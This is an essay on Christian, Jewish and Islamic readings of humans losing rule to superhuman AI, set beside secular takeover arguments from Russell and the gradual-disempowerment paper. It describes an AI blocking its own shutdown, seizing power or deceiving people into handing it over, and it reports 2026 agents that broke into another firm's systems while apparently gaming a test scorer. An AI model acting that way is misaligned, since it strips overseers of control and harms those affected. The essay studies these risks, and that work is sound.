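# Theological readings of humans displaced from rule by superhuman AI

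## The order of rule in Genesis and the fear of losing control to AI

Judaism, Christianity and Islam broadly teach that humans rule the other creatures of the earth on God's behalf and answer to him. Jews and Christians find this grant of rule in the first chapter of Genesis. Muslims speak of humanity as *khalifa*, a Qur'anic word that translators render as vicegerent, steward or successor. Theologians have argued for centuries about how well humans fill this position. Artificial intelligence raises a different question, whether humans could lose the position to something they built.

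Superhuman AI is AI that outperforms humans at nearly all the thinking on which ruling depends. If such systems came to decide how people live and what happens to the earth, humans would be displaced, meaning they would lose effective rule, whether or not they survived and prospered. Religious readings treat this displacement as usurpation (taking a rule to which one has no right), as abdication (giving up a rule that one had a duty to keep), or as a second Babel, after the tower whose builders God scatters in Genesis 11. AI researchers talk instead about loss of control, a state in which humans can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems. Loss of control is close to displacement but not the same. A program could escape its operators on one network without changing who governs the world. And some researchers think humans could lose effective rule even if every AI system kept doing what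 its operator asked.

### Who rules, and under whom

In Genesis 1:26-28 God decides to make humankind in his image and, in the same sentence, to give it rule. *Does Artificial Intelligence Change Our Understanding of the Imago Dei?* (Lumbreras, 2022) quotes the passage in full. God grants humans "dominion over the fish of the sea", the birds, the cattle, every creeping thing and the whole earth, then blesses them and tells them to "fill the earth, and subdue it". The list includes neither other humans nor anything humans make. To include AI, a reader has to extend the grant, either by counting computers as part of the earth because they are made of metal and sand, or by appealing to Psalm 8, which puts "all things" under human feet, though the psalmist's examples are sheep, oxen, wild beasts, birds and fish.

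In Genesis 1, God appoints humans to rule when he makes them, before they have done anything to earn it or shown any skill at ruling. In Psalm 8, the psalmist finds this puzzling. He looks at the moon and the stars and asks why God should be mindful of human beings. His only answer is that God has crowned them and set them over the works of his hands. The psalmist also places humans a little below *elohim*, which translators translate as God, gods or angels, so humans have something above them as well as below.

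As for whom the ruler answers to, Genesis 1 has no clause about a reckoning, but God starts setting terms at once. In the next two verses he assigns plants as food to humans and animals alike, and only after the flood, in Genesis 9, does he allow humans meat. A ruler who takes his menu from someone else is no sovereign. In Genesis 2 and 3 God gives the first humans a command and questions them when they break it. Psalm 115:16 has the division of territory in a single line: the heavens are the LORD's, and the earth he has given to human beings. Taken alone, "given" could mean an outright gift. Beside Psalm 24, where the earth and everything in it still belong to the LORD, it looks more like a tenancy. (Earlier in Psalm 115 the poet ridicules idols, gods of silver and gold that human hands have made and that can neither speak nor see.)

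Together these passages give the dominion order, the ranking in which God rules humans and humans rule other earthly creatures. Humans' right to rule those creatures comes from God.

On the functional reading of the image of God, being in the image means holding the office of ruling for him, not having a faculty such as reason. Dorobantu (2022), in *Imago Dei in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, traces the idea to the ancient Near East, where the image of a god was typically a king or pharaoh who represented that god on earth and exercised authority on his behalf. On this account, the writer of Genesis extends the royal title to the whole human species. Lumbreras quotes the biblical scholar J. Richard Middleton on "the royal office or calling of human beings". An older view places the image in the mind; Augustine found it in memory, intellect and will, and Aquinas in reason. Dorobantu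 reports that this view has few adherents now, mostly because researchers keep finding the supposedly unique faculties, in whole or in part, in other animals. A third view, which owes much to Karl Barth, places the image in the relationships humans have with God and with one another.

How much humans would lose by being displaced depends on which of these readings is right. If the image of God is reason, humans could lose every position of power and keep the image. On the functional reading the loss may go deeper, though that depends on whether someone who cannot exercise an office still holds it, as an exiled king might claim to. Disability theologians had already raised a version of this problem on other grounds. If the image is a function, Lumbreras notes, people who cannot perform the function seem to have less of the image. With AI, something else might also perform the function better,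 and Dorobantu asks whether a better ruler would then have a better claim to the image.

### Takeover and the gorilla problem

The secular argument for displacement starts from human dominance over other species, which the writer of Genesis also takes for granted, and explains it by intelligence, without appeal to God or appointment. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading textbook on AI, makes this argument in *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022). He argues that humans have power over the world and its other species because they are intelligent, and that they are going to build systems more intelligent than they are. They will therefore have to keep power, permanently, over things more powerful than themselves. Russell finds the same expectation in Alan Turing's 1951 lecture in Manchester. Turing thought that machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers"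 and that people should at some stage expect them to take control.

Russell calls this the gorilla problem. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans. The gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow", he writes in *Human Compatible* (2019), in a passage that *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) reproduces. Many people are fond of gorillas, and a few spend their careers protecting them, but the gorillas' prospects still depend on decisions about forests and money in which they have no say. Russell was still using the comparison in December 2025, when it was among the topics of The Diary Of CEO's podcast episode *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI*.

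Russell argues that a machine could take control without being told to, because of what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a system a fixed objective and the system finds the best means to it. People are bad at writing down everything they care about, so a very capable machine will pursue what they wrote, even at the expense of what they left out. It will do this better if it has power, which Russell defines as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of what others want or do. His argument doesn't require the machine to be conscious or malicious. Nor does he think an off switch would help. His earlier article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, points out that a machine cannot reach its objective once somebody has turned it off, so a superintelligent one would foresee the attempt and block it. He compares beating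 it to the switch to beating AlphaGo, the program that defeated the world champion at Go, "just by putting stones on the right squares".

Critics have disputed the claim that intelligence leads to domination. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that people who fear AI read a male appetite for power into the idea of intelligence, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun says that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless someone builds it in. Russell replies that the instinct is unnecessary, because staying in operation and acquiring resources help achieve almost any goal. The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that a program could be clever enough to subvert human society and yet fail to understand that it was causing problems for people. Russell responds that a machine may understand that people mind without caring, and that this knowledge won't affect its behaviour if its objective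 doesn't take it into account.

These replies hold if advanced AI really does pursue a fixed objective without restraint, and that is the weak joint in the argument. Russell himself thinks the outcome avoidable. He proposes machines that remain uncertain about what humans want, and that therefore defer to people and accept correction. The analogy has a gap in the same place, since the ancestors of the gorilla had no hand in the design of humans, whereas developers decide a great deal about the systems they make. (On the other side of the ledger, no gorilla was ever in a race to produce humans before the gorillas next door.)

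The Next Web describes Russell's question as whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines. Supremacy means ranking above others, while autonomy means running one's own life. Gorillas have lost their supremacy and keep their autonomy only as long as humans allow it, but a human population might conceivably lose its supremacy and keep a fair amount of autonomy. In Genesis, God grants humans rank over other creatures, so believers could have something to mourn in a future that a secular liberal would find tolerable.

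### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humans could lose influence in small steps, without a takeover, as economies, states and cultures stop needing human participation. It assumes that these systems serve human interests tolerably well today for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also cannot run without people, so any that ruins its people eventually ruins itself. Kulveit and colleagues think that this dependence matters more than the steering, and that hardly anyone notices it because no one has seen an economy or a state without it. AI that replaces human labour and thought would remove that dependence.

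In the economy, the dependence works through wages. Labour has received around 60 per cent of US output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for around 70 per cent of that output. Firms make what people want because people have money, and people have money mainly because firms need their work. If AI did the work better and more cheaply, a firm that insisted on human oversight of its investments and suppliers would fall behind one that did not. A company could also copy AI labour for the price of the computing, while a human expert takes years to train and comes with payroll taxes and safety rules. Young people would see this coming and stop training for the threatened jobs, and the resulting shortage of workers would make the switch to AI more necessary. As wages shrank, so would people's power to boycott, to strike and to influence firms as customers.

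Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways this could end. In relative disempowerment, people remain well off through shares, redistribution or a basic income, but have less and less say in economic decisions. Such an economy might be booming by the usual measures. In absolute disempowerment, humans struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

Culture also depends on people, though in a less obvious way. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as variants that compete to spread, and until now every variant has needed human hosts. A creed that destroyed the people who held it tended to disappear with them, which put a rough limit on how bad a creed could get. That limit weakens once AI systems also write, pass on and select cultural material. In their small, early example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed a moody, sometimes hostile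 personality in 2023 and called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then slip into the same character after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues say the harm was slight, but the character spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

People have ordinary reasons to let this happen. AI companions and tutors are cheap and do not run out of patience, and opting out becomes harder once friends and colleagues have opted in. The milder outcome need not look like decline. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, while their cultures remain marginal in the surrounding states.

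Lastly, governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and the army. Kulveit and colleagues, following the sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that this need pushed states towards public schooling and wider political rights. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less, so they have less reason to listen to them. A state that taxed AI companies instead of workers would be in a similar position. Its security forces would also never refuse an order and could spot a protest before it formed, and its laws would be so intricate that citizens would need AI to read them. Competition pushes each country in this direction, since a government that keeps humans in every post risks falling behind a rival that does not.

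Much of the paper's case rests on the claim that problems in one of these systems would more probably spread to the others than be corrected by them, as they would be if the state restrained the market or public opinion restrained the state. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and media, win looser rules and friendlier attitudes, and so replace more workers. Attempts to correct the problems can also backfire. If the state pays everyone out of AI wealth, people stop depending on employers but start depending on a government that no longer depends on them. If the state polices AI-made culture to protect citizens from manipulation, it gains control over what they see and think. And if citizens get more direct power over the state as a safeguard, a culture already distorted by AI can influence the law more directly. All of this can happen without any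 AI disobeying anyone, because each AI can follow its instructions exactly while companies, officials and consumers respond to their incentives.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback in this account runs only one way. People notice what is happening to them, argue about it, organise and fight, and Jedlička thinks a forecast in which society slides into catastrophe "without meaningful opposition" leaves out most of what sociologists study. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. He adds that the mere expectation of superhuman AI could cause upheavals before any such system exists, and he calls this a social singularity.

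The objection is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and they list possible defences, including compulsory human oversight of critical decisions and taxes on AI revenue. But they predict that such limits will mostly delay the outcome, because the more wealth people forgo by keeping a limit, the stronger the incentive to get round it. They therefore consider opposition but expect it to lose, and they offer no theory of when it might win. Jedlička has no such theory either. He widens the range of possible futures without showing that the bad one is improbable. They disagree about how much those who hold back lose to competitors, which neither paper measures.

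### Where things stood in 2026

In 2022 Russell thought that general-purpose AI still needed conceptual breakthroughs, and he called the language systems of the day brittle. By autumn 2026, developers were reporting trouble much closer to what he had warned about. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision, had several times gone beyond what their developers authorised. In July, agents in an OpenAI security test broke into another company's systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that some 700 agents had taken part, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked. The attack resembles the behaviour of the machine in Russell's argument, which overrides whatever stands between it and its objective, though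 it was far from an attempt to rule.

AI also does a growing share of the work of building AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The figure calls for some caution, because humans supervise that work and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026) that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed. This is the sort of resistance that Jedlička expects,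 and it comes from the people with the most to gain from speed. But Anthropic committed on its own only to the evaluators. Coordinating the pace requires rivals to cooperate, and Kulveit and colleagues would expect the effort to stall there.

The Catholic Church made its own major statement in the same year with *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical, or formal teaching letter from a pope. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) describes its subject as "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". Leo XIV signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on labour and capital in response to the industrial age, and released it on 25 May. Villanova University's *Pope Leo XIV Releases First Encyclical, "Magnifica Humanitas"* (2026) gives its length as 42,000 words in five chapters.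 The Vatican's earlier document on AI, *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), was a note from two of its departments, and the commentary *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading* considers the move from a departmental text to papal social teaching the main advance. Catholics owe such teaching serious assent, although it is not an infallible definition, while others can judge it by its arguments.

### The seizure case and the handover case

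Two imagined cases make it easier to see what a given objection to displacement really objects to.

In the seizure case, an AI takes control against human wishes. It might be Russell's machine with a badly written objective, which acquires computers, money and weapons because it needs them and disables the people who try to stop it. The case includes any takeover that humans oppose, however the AI treats them afterwards.

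In the handover case, humans pass decisions to AI one by one, the AI governs them well, and they can no longer take the decisions back. A finance ministry lets an AI draft the budget because its drafts are better. Courts and hospitals do the same, and then the army does. Nobody ever votes to hand over the whole government. Elections continue, and ministers sign what the systems prepare. Crime is low and public services work. Two generations later, no human understands the machinery of government well enough to run it, and the state needs so little from its citizens that their refusal to cooperate would not matter.

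The handover case resembles what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, except that it stipulates that people remain comfortable. Kulveit and colleagues think this comfort may well not last, because they expect a government that no longer needs its people to grow careless of them. The stipulation may be unrealistic, but it removes suffering, and with it the easiest reason to object. Real events could also blur the line between a handover and a seizure. For instance, if the AI had deceived people into each small transfer of power, what looked like a handover would have been a seizure.

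Some secular writers object to humans losing control to AI even if no one suffers. Kulveit and colleagues write that a prosperous version of this outcome, in which nobody's quality of life fell below today's, would still be "an enormous loss of human potential", because humanity could no longer direct its resources towards ends it chose.

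## Whether greater ability gives a right to rule

In the handover case, AI governs people well, perhaps better than any human government has managed. On the functional reading of the image of God, that would seem to give it the better claim to the image. The argument runs:

1. Being in the image of God consists in ruling the earth on his behalf.
2. Whoever rules best fulfils that calling best.
3. Superhuman AI would rule better than humans.
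4. So the image of God, or at least the office of ruling for him, passes to AI.

Dorobantu raises this argument as a series of questions and then tries to answer it. He first concedes that humans have set a low bar, since they inflict enormous suffering on farm animals and are heating the atmosphere, which is not how God's representatives should behave. He also doubts that AI would need to rebel to gain power. People already let algorithms choose what they see on social media and decide how much they can borrow. They dislike this in principle but accept it because it is convenient, and he can imagine them granting AI most or all power in the same way.

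Dorobantu borrows three possible roles for a superintelligent AI from the philosopher Nick Bostrom: an oracle that answers questions, a genie that carries out commands, and a sovereign that governs the world on an open-ended mandate. Only the sovereign would replace humans as rulers. People could consult an oracle that knew far more than they did and still decide for themselves. Pharaoh does something similar in Genesis 41 when he finds nobody wiser than Joseph and puts him in charge of Egypt, but keeps the throne. Lumbreras suggests that machines trained to help with moral and political decisions could even make humans "better bearers of God's image" on the functional reading. The AI's skill would then count in the humans' favour, as a good minister's skill does for a king.

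### Image and office

Against the first premise, a writer for the C.S. Lewis Institute points out that in Genesis 1 God creates humans in his image before telling them to rule. Verses 27 and 28 follow that order, but in verse 26 God announces the image and the rule together, and the Hebrew can mean "so that they may rule", which would make ruling the purpose of the image. Even so, a thing can have a purpose without always serving it, just as a fire engine parked in the garage is still a fire engine. The text ties image and rule closely together but leaves room for a human being to bear the image without ruling anything.

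On the relational reading, which places the image of God in humans' relationships with God and one another, an AI would come no closer to that image by running the planet flawlessly. Dorobantu doesn't think this settles the matter, because machines might come to have relationships too. He mentions a Google engineer's claim in 2022 that LaMDA, a conversational AI, had become sentient. The theologian Ted Peters holds that "nobody is at home" in such machines. Dorobantu shares the intuition but finds it hard to prove, since no one has convincingly explained what makes humans conscious either.

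Dorobantu bases his answer on vulnerability. People form deep relationships because they are mortal and need one another, and in doing so they risk getting hurt. An AI with backup copies on several computers risks very little, and one that calculated the best outcome of every choice would never fall in love, because doing so is unreasonable. Christians also believe that God made himself vulnerable in Christ, even dying on a cross, so on Dorobantu's account humans resemble God in their love and vulnerability rather than in their power.

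Some of this is out of date. "Cold calculator" is a fair description of a Go program but a poor one of chatbots trained on an enormous range of human writing. A system is also not obviously invulnerable if its owners can retrain or delete it. The theological point doesn't depend on either claim, because if likeness to God shows in love and weakness, superior ability is no evidence of it in anyone. But a theologian who accepts this argument needs a basis other than the image of God for objecting to displacement, because if ruling has nothing to do with that image, humans who lose all their power lose none of it.

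### The case for appointment

Someone could accept that the image of God consists in ruling and still deny that the most capable ruler has the best claim to rule. Unlike a skill, an office must be conferred. A retired diplomat may understand French interests better than the French ambassador but still cannot sign agreements for France. Humanity's appointment to rule in Genesis 1 was likewise not a reward for skill.

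Dorobantu could make this reply, because he defines the functional reading partly by "our election by God", meaning that God chose humans for the task. Oddly, he doesn't use it when he answers the argument, perhaps because he is looking for what makes humans distinctive, and being appointed would not show that humans have a quality AI lacks. But that hardly matters to the question of who may rule, since an appointment can give authority to someone with no unique qualities, as it does to an ambassador.

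A defender of the competence argument can point out that God takes performance into account in the Bible. In the parable of the talents in Matthew 25, a master takes money from the servant who buried it and gives it to the servant who made the most. In 1 Samuel, Saul loses the kingship because he disobeys God. Humans who have wrecked their share of the earth might expect to lose their rule too. But in both stories, the one who gave the trust is also the one who takes it away. Even David, whom Samuel has already anointed as the next king, refuses to kill Saul when he finds him defenceless in a cave.

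So appointment doesn't make human rule permanent, but it does mean that an AI could not establish a title merely by governing well. What would count as evidence that God had transferred the office is harder to say. A believer who thinks that God makes his appointments known through events might take two centuries of benign AI government as exactly that evidence. (Muslims meet a similar difficulty over the *khalifa*, whom God can replace.)

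Disability raises a different objection. According to the magazine Earth and Altar, the functional view in general "comes perilously close to disenfranchising" people who cannot carry out the task. A competence test comes closer still. If ruling better means having more of the image of God, an able governor has more of it than a farmhand, and a newborn or a person with advanced dementia has almost none. Lumbreras warns that grading the image among humans would be theologically dangerous. Anyone who bases human equality on the image of God has to reject the test even before considering AI.

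The defender's best reply is to attribute dominion to the species rather than to individuals. God says "let *them* have dominion", so perhaps humanity holds the office jointly and each person shares in it by belonging, as citizens who never stand for election still share in self-government. This would include newborns, but it also revives the competence argument, because one can now compare humanity as a whole with AI as a whole. The disability objection has less force at that level, but it still has some. If a person doesn't lose the image of God through incapacity, a defender has to explain why a species would, and the obvious explanations bring back the idea that humans had to earn it.

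### What ruling well involves

Whether AI would rule better depends partly on how one judges a ruler. Judged by results such as less hunger and fewer extinctions, superhuman AI could plausibly do better than humans have. Christian writers have usually asked about motives as well. In *The City of God*, written in the early fifth century, Augustine warns that the lust for ruling "lays waste men's hearts". A chapter earlier, he says that good rulers serve the people they seem to command, and that they act out of mercy instead of pride. An AI with no inner life would have neither the lust for power he warns against nor the mercy he expects of a good ruler.

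Dorobantu's own reply is that humans have a larger task than organising the world efficiently. He follows the Romanian Orthodox theologian Dumitru Stăniloae, for whom humans have a priestly vocation to raise the world towards God, so that they can meet him in it. Dorobantu contrasts this with the futurists Ray Kurzweil and James Lovelock, who see humans as midwives to machines that will fill the universe with intelligence. He answers that information is not spirit, and that a universe saturated with information would have no point without God's love for it. As far as physicists can tell, such a universe would end in heat death anyway.

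Dorobantu's reply concedes that AI "may indeed outmatch us" on the historical, as opposed to the spiritual, side of dominion (the historical side includes budgets, courts and forests). In the handover case, humans could keep the priesthood and lose the government, and his reply gives no reason to object. Stăniloae's account may support a stronger objection than Dorobantu draws from it. Stăniloae describes the world as the place where "humankind's free work" meets God's, and people can do little free work if their decisions no longer change anything.

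### Rational creatures ruling one another

Even if AI ruled better than humans, and ruling were all there was to the divine image, AI could gain the image without humans losing it. Kawuki Mukasa, a retired priest writing in The Anglican, expects AI that can reason and make moral decisions to break "the privileged link between divinity and humanity". He wants theology to make room for other bearers of the divine image, and he thinks that dismissing such minds as lesser would repeat the pattern of colonialism and slavery. The larger community he describes would still have to settle who governs whom.

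In *The City of God* (book 19, chapter 15), Augustine takes Genesis 1:26 to mean that God did not intend his rational creature to have dominion "over anything but the irrational creation", so humans were to rule beasts and not one another. He notes that the righteous men of the earliest times were shepherds rather than kings. He also holds that slavery came from sin and that nobody is a slave by nature.

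Augustine was thinking of men and cattle, but if his principle concerns reason as such, it also covers machines. A rational AI could not rightly rule humans, because humans are rational too. Greater intelligence would not change this, since Augustine distinguishes only between creatures that have reason and creatures that lack it. Angels, who are abler than humans, are an older test of the same point. It also follows that humans could not rightly rule a rational AI, which is awkward for Russell's proposal of machines that defer to people and accept correction. If those machines were rational, keeping them deferential would look a lot like slavery under Augustine's principle.

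Augustine also holds that God justly imposes servitude as a punishment for sin, and that even a wicked conqueror's victory carries out a divine judgment. He could therefore call AI rule unnatural and still advise people to put up with it, just as he endorses the apostle Paul's advice that slaves serve their masters.

Eight centuries later, Aquinas quotes Augustine's sentence as an objection in *Summa Theologiae*. He answers it by distinguishing a master, who uses a slave for the master's own ends, from a governor, who directs free people towards their own good or the common good. Aquinas thinks slavery could not have existed in Eden, because it hurts the slave. He thinks government would have existed there, because a society needs someone to look after the common good, and because anyone who surpasses others in knowledge and virtue ought to use those gifts for the benefit of the rest.

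The competence argument has a respectable precedent in Aquinas, who defends human rule over animals on the ground that providence governs lower things through higher ones. He says that animals have an instinct for particular acts, while humans have a practical wisdom that extends to everything they do. A superhuman AI would presumably have more of this general practical wisdom than humans have.

But Aquinas requires a ruler to have virtue as well as knowledge, and Russell's machine with its badly written objective has only knowledge. Aquinas also says that a free person, unlike a slave, "has the disposal of himself". This distinction doesn't quite cover the handover case, where people are governed for their own good, as free subjects should be, but cannot take back the decisions they handed over. A medieval subject could not dismiss his king either, so Aquinas would probably call the loss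 of control slavery only if it reached into people's private lives.

### Leo XIV on power and understanding

Leo XIV rejects the idea that technical power gives a right to govern (*Magnifica Humanitas*, para. 110). He also denies that AI understands (para. 99), and adds that humanity, "magnificent and wounded", "must not be replaced or surpassed" (para. 126).

Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, the head of the Vatican's doctrinal office, reads that last claim more narrowly than as a ban on machines that do anything better than people. In *Address by His Eminence Card. Victor Manuel Fernández* (2026), he takes it as an answer to posthumanists who think that humanity has passed its expiry date and should give way to a new form of life. In the paragraphs leading up to the claim, Leo celebrates what people have achieved despite their failings, including Beethoven's Ninth Symphony, the Red Cross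 and the end of apartheid. Leo also does not object to every wish to go beyond human limits. In paragraph 127 he says that God calls humans to transcend themselves, through grace.

Leo's remarks on limits also count against ranking creatures by ability. He writes in paragraph 118 that humans often flourish "through" their limitations, and in paragraph 119 that limits leave room for compassion. But on Fernández's reading, paragraph 126 barely applies to the handover case, because nobody in that case has replaced or redesigned humanity. People still write symphonies and nurse the wounded, but they no longer govern.

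So more depends on paragraph 110, and on whether it needs the denial in paragraph 99, which is easier to challenge than paragraph 110 itself. Lumbreras takes a similar view of present-day AI, which she compares to a cockatoo that has learned to say "I love you". But she accepts that nobody can observe another being's inner life directly, and she leaves open whether a different technology could produce one. Fernández is firmer, saying that God directly creates the spiritual dimension of a person and that no technological system can reproduce it. A Catholic may accept this on faith, but it gives an unbeliever no reason to think that AI will never understand anything.

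If AI did understand, Leo's argument that technical power gives no right to govern would still hold, since tyrants generally understand what they are doing and this has never turned their force into authority. But Leo would lose a second defence, that an AI which understands nothing has no wisdom that could entitle it to govern. Advocates of AI rule could then appeal to its wisdom instead of its power, and Aquinas's account of government gives them a basis for doing so. Leo's argument about power wouldn't answer them. He would have to fall back on God's appointment of humans, or argue that even a wise governor needs the consent of the governed.

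The principle would also apply to humans if AI systems had understanding. Developers govern these systems because they have the technical power to train, correct and delete them, but that power alone would not give developers a right to govern them either.

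## The Fall as obedience to a creature humans were meant to rule

Some biblical scholars read the story of Adam and Eve as a breakdown of the order in which humans rule over animals. In Genesis 3, a serpent talks the first humans into eating fruit that God has forbidden. On this reading, part of their error is taking direction from an animal they should have been ruling. That would make the story a precedent of sorts for humans who defer to a clever creature of lower rank, although the serpent speaks only briefly and does not rule over anything.

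### How the order runs backwards

In Genesis 1:28 God puts humans over every living thing that moves on the earth. Genesis 3:1 introduces the serpent as the craftiest of the wild animals God had made. Ansell (2001) connects the two verses in *The Call of Wisdom/The Voice of the Serpent*. The serpent moves along the ground, so it belongs with the sixth-day creatures God placed under human rule, and Adam has already named it with the rest. The Briefing's *Genesis 3:1-6* makes the same point about rank and adds that the tempter comes from among the beasts, not from outside the created order.

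God has told the man not to eat from the tree of the knowledge of good and evil, and warned him that he will die if he does. The serpent tells the woman that the warning is false. She believes it and eats, and the man eats too. Authority should have run from God through the humans to the animals, but the humans follow an animal's advice against God's command.

The serpent gives no orders, however. Hess follows the conversation almost word by word in *The roles of the woman and the man in Genesis 3*. God had said that the man could eat from every tree but one. The serpent repeats most of God's sentence with a "not" in front of it. The woman corrects the serpent, but she leaves out God's "every" and softens "you will surely die" to "lest you die". The serpent then denies the warning in God's own emphatic phrasing. The woman looks at the fruit and decides for herself.

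The biblical scholar G. K. Beale thinks this sort of persuasion amounts to rule. In *Garden Temple* (2015), he calls humans God's vice-regents, or deputies, and argues that Adam was a priest as well as a king. His evidence is that the two Hebrew verbs for Adam's work in the garden, "cultivate" and "keep", appear together elsewhere only to describe Israelites serving God and guarding his word, or priests looking after the tabernacle. On this reading, Adam's job included keeping unclean things out, but he let the serpent in and allowed it to "rule over" him. Andy Naselli, in Christ Over All's *The Deceitful Snake in Genesis 3*, quotes another of Beale's books, where Beale says more bluntly that Adam should have killed the snake, and that it ended up ruling the couple "by persuading them with deceptive words".

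It seems fair to say that the humans obeyed the serpent, since they followed its word over God's on the one thing God had forbidden. But "rule" is a strong word for one successful conversation, just as a swindler who talks a king out of his purse doesn't become king.

The man's behaviour is stranger than the woman's, because he is with her in Genesis 3:6 and says nothing. Chapman (2019), in *The Breath of Life*, argues that by breathing into the man, God commissioned him to speak on God's behalf to the creatures God formed afterwards. On this view, the man's silence is a failure to guard the garden. Some versions of the reversal also rank the man above the woman. Biblical eLearning (2025), in a guide to lectures by Kenneth Mathews, gives the created order as God, man, woman and serpent, and the order in Genesis 3 as serpent, woman, man and God. The Biblical Archaeology Society criticises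 a similar ranking by the scholar Jerome Walsh as patriarchal. The reading does not need to rank the man above the woman, because in Genesis 1:28 God gives rule to male and female together, and the serpent ranks below both.

A bigger difficulty is that God grants dominion in Genesis 1, while the Eden story starts in Genesis 2, which historical scholars usually assign to a different author. In Eden nobody tells the man to rule the animals. He names them, and scholars disagree about what that means. *Who Has Dominion, Man or Animal?* (2026), a collection of commentators' remarks, quotes Victor Hamilton and H. L. Ellison, who both take naming as an act of authority. Ellison points to 2 Kings, where foreign rulers rename the kings they install in Judah. Walker-Jones thinks the naming implies kinship. Ansell avoids the question of authorship by reading the Bible in its final form. Beale finds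 the two chapters already joined in a Dead Sea Scrolls text that describes God making Adam to rule in the garden of Eden. The combination is therefore at least about two thousand years old, even if the writer of Genesis 3 did not intend it.

Hess instead thinks the couple wanted to know as God knows and to use God's gifts as they pleased, which makes their sin a grab at something above them. The serpent's offer, "you will be like God", supports this reading. So does God's judgment, in which he faults the man for listening to his wife but never faults anyone for obeying an animal. Readers who take the first three chapters together will find the reversal, but it was probably not the narrator's main concern.

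### Ruling and going down

Rabbinic commentators found a reversal in Genesis 1 itself, before the serpent appears. In unvowelled Hebrew, the word for "let them rule" in Genesis 1:26 looks the same as a word for "let them go down". Genesis Rabbah, a collection of rabbinic commentary from around the fifth century, plays on the resemblance. In it, Rabbi Hanina says that humans will rule if they merit it and will otherwise go down (Sefaria, *Midrash Genesis Rabba (Vilna edition), 8:12*). Rabbi Yaakov of Kfar Hanin says that those who are in God's image and likeness will rule, and those who are not will go down.

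Rashi, the eleventh-century French commentator, writes that an unworthy man will sink lower than the animals, "and the beast will rule over him" (quoted in Sefaria's *Some Jewish Texts on Gen 1:26-30*). A later commentary on Sefaria reads the order of the creatures in the verse as a series of levels, in which a sinner drops from the human level to that of the fish, then the birds, the land animals and the swarming things, depending on the gravity of his sin.

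This reading is a pun, and the rabbis knew that the plain sense was "rule", but it makes human dominion conditional on worthiness. In Rashi's version, the beast rules because the human has sunk beneath it, and he doesn't suggest that the beast has earned anything. A believer who applied his note to superhuman AI would therefore see AI rule as a judgment on humans rather than a reward for the AI, and could answer anyone who thinks that the ablest governor should inherit the office. Rabbi Yaakov's version is harder to accept, since it apparently means that people can lose the image of God by behaving badly. Many Jews and Christians would resist that, because in Genesis 9:6, well after the Fall, God still forbids murder on the ground that he made humans in his image.

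### Disobedience from below

Christian theologians explained the disorder after Eden as a punishment that matched the sin, in which someone who disobeys the one above him loses the obedience of what is below him. Augustine, in *City of God* (book 14, chapter 15), says the punishment for disobedience was itself disobedience. He means people's disobedience to themselves, and does not discuss animals here. Before they sinned, the first humans wanted to do only what they could do. Since then, people's thoughts have troubled them and their bodies have hurt, aged and died against their will. The flesh, which was once subject to people, now "torments us by insubordination".

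Aquinas extends the punishment for the Fall from human flesh to other creatures. In *Of Things Pertaining To The First Man’s Will*, question 95 of the first part of the *Summa*, he quotes Augustine on the couple's shame at feeling "the impulse of disobedience in the flesh". In question 96, he says that God also punished man through "the disobedience of those creatures which should be subject to him", and that before the Fall nothing naturally subject to humans disobeyed them. He connects the two by arguing that people can master other things in the same way that they master what is within themselves, which implies that someone who can't control his own appetites should expect little control over animals.

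Extending the rule to AI is an inference that goes beyond Augustine, Aquinas and the biblical scholars above, who are explaining Genesis. The argument would be that AI systems, as part of the earth, also belong under human rule, and that humans who rebelled against their maker now face a rebellion by what they have made.

The weak step is counting AI among the creatures subject to humans. A reader already has to stretch the grant of dominion in Genesis 1 to cover AI, and Aquinas adds a difficulty by distinguishing two kinds of mastery. Adam ruled animals by commanding them, and he ruled plants and inanimate things by using them "without hindrance". AI fits neither kind neatly, because it is inanimate, yet people give it instructions in ordinary language, which it does not always follow. Augustine describes a man who angrily crushes a quill that writes badly, and calls such anger less reasonable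 than anger at a person. If AI is like the quill, it cannot disobey anyone, but its failures would still be a hindrance, as thorns and thistles are after the Fall. The inference survives in that form, but it treats an AI that wrecks a power grid as the same kind of hindrance as those plants.

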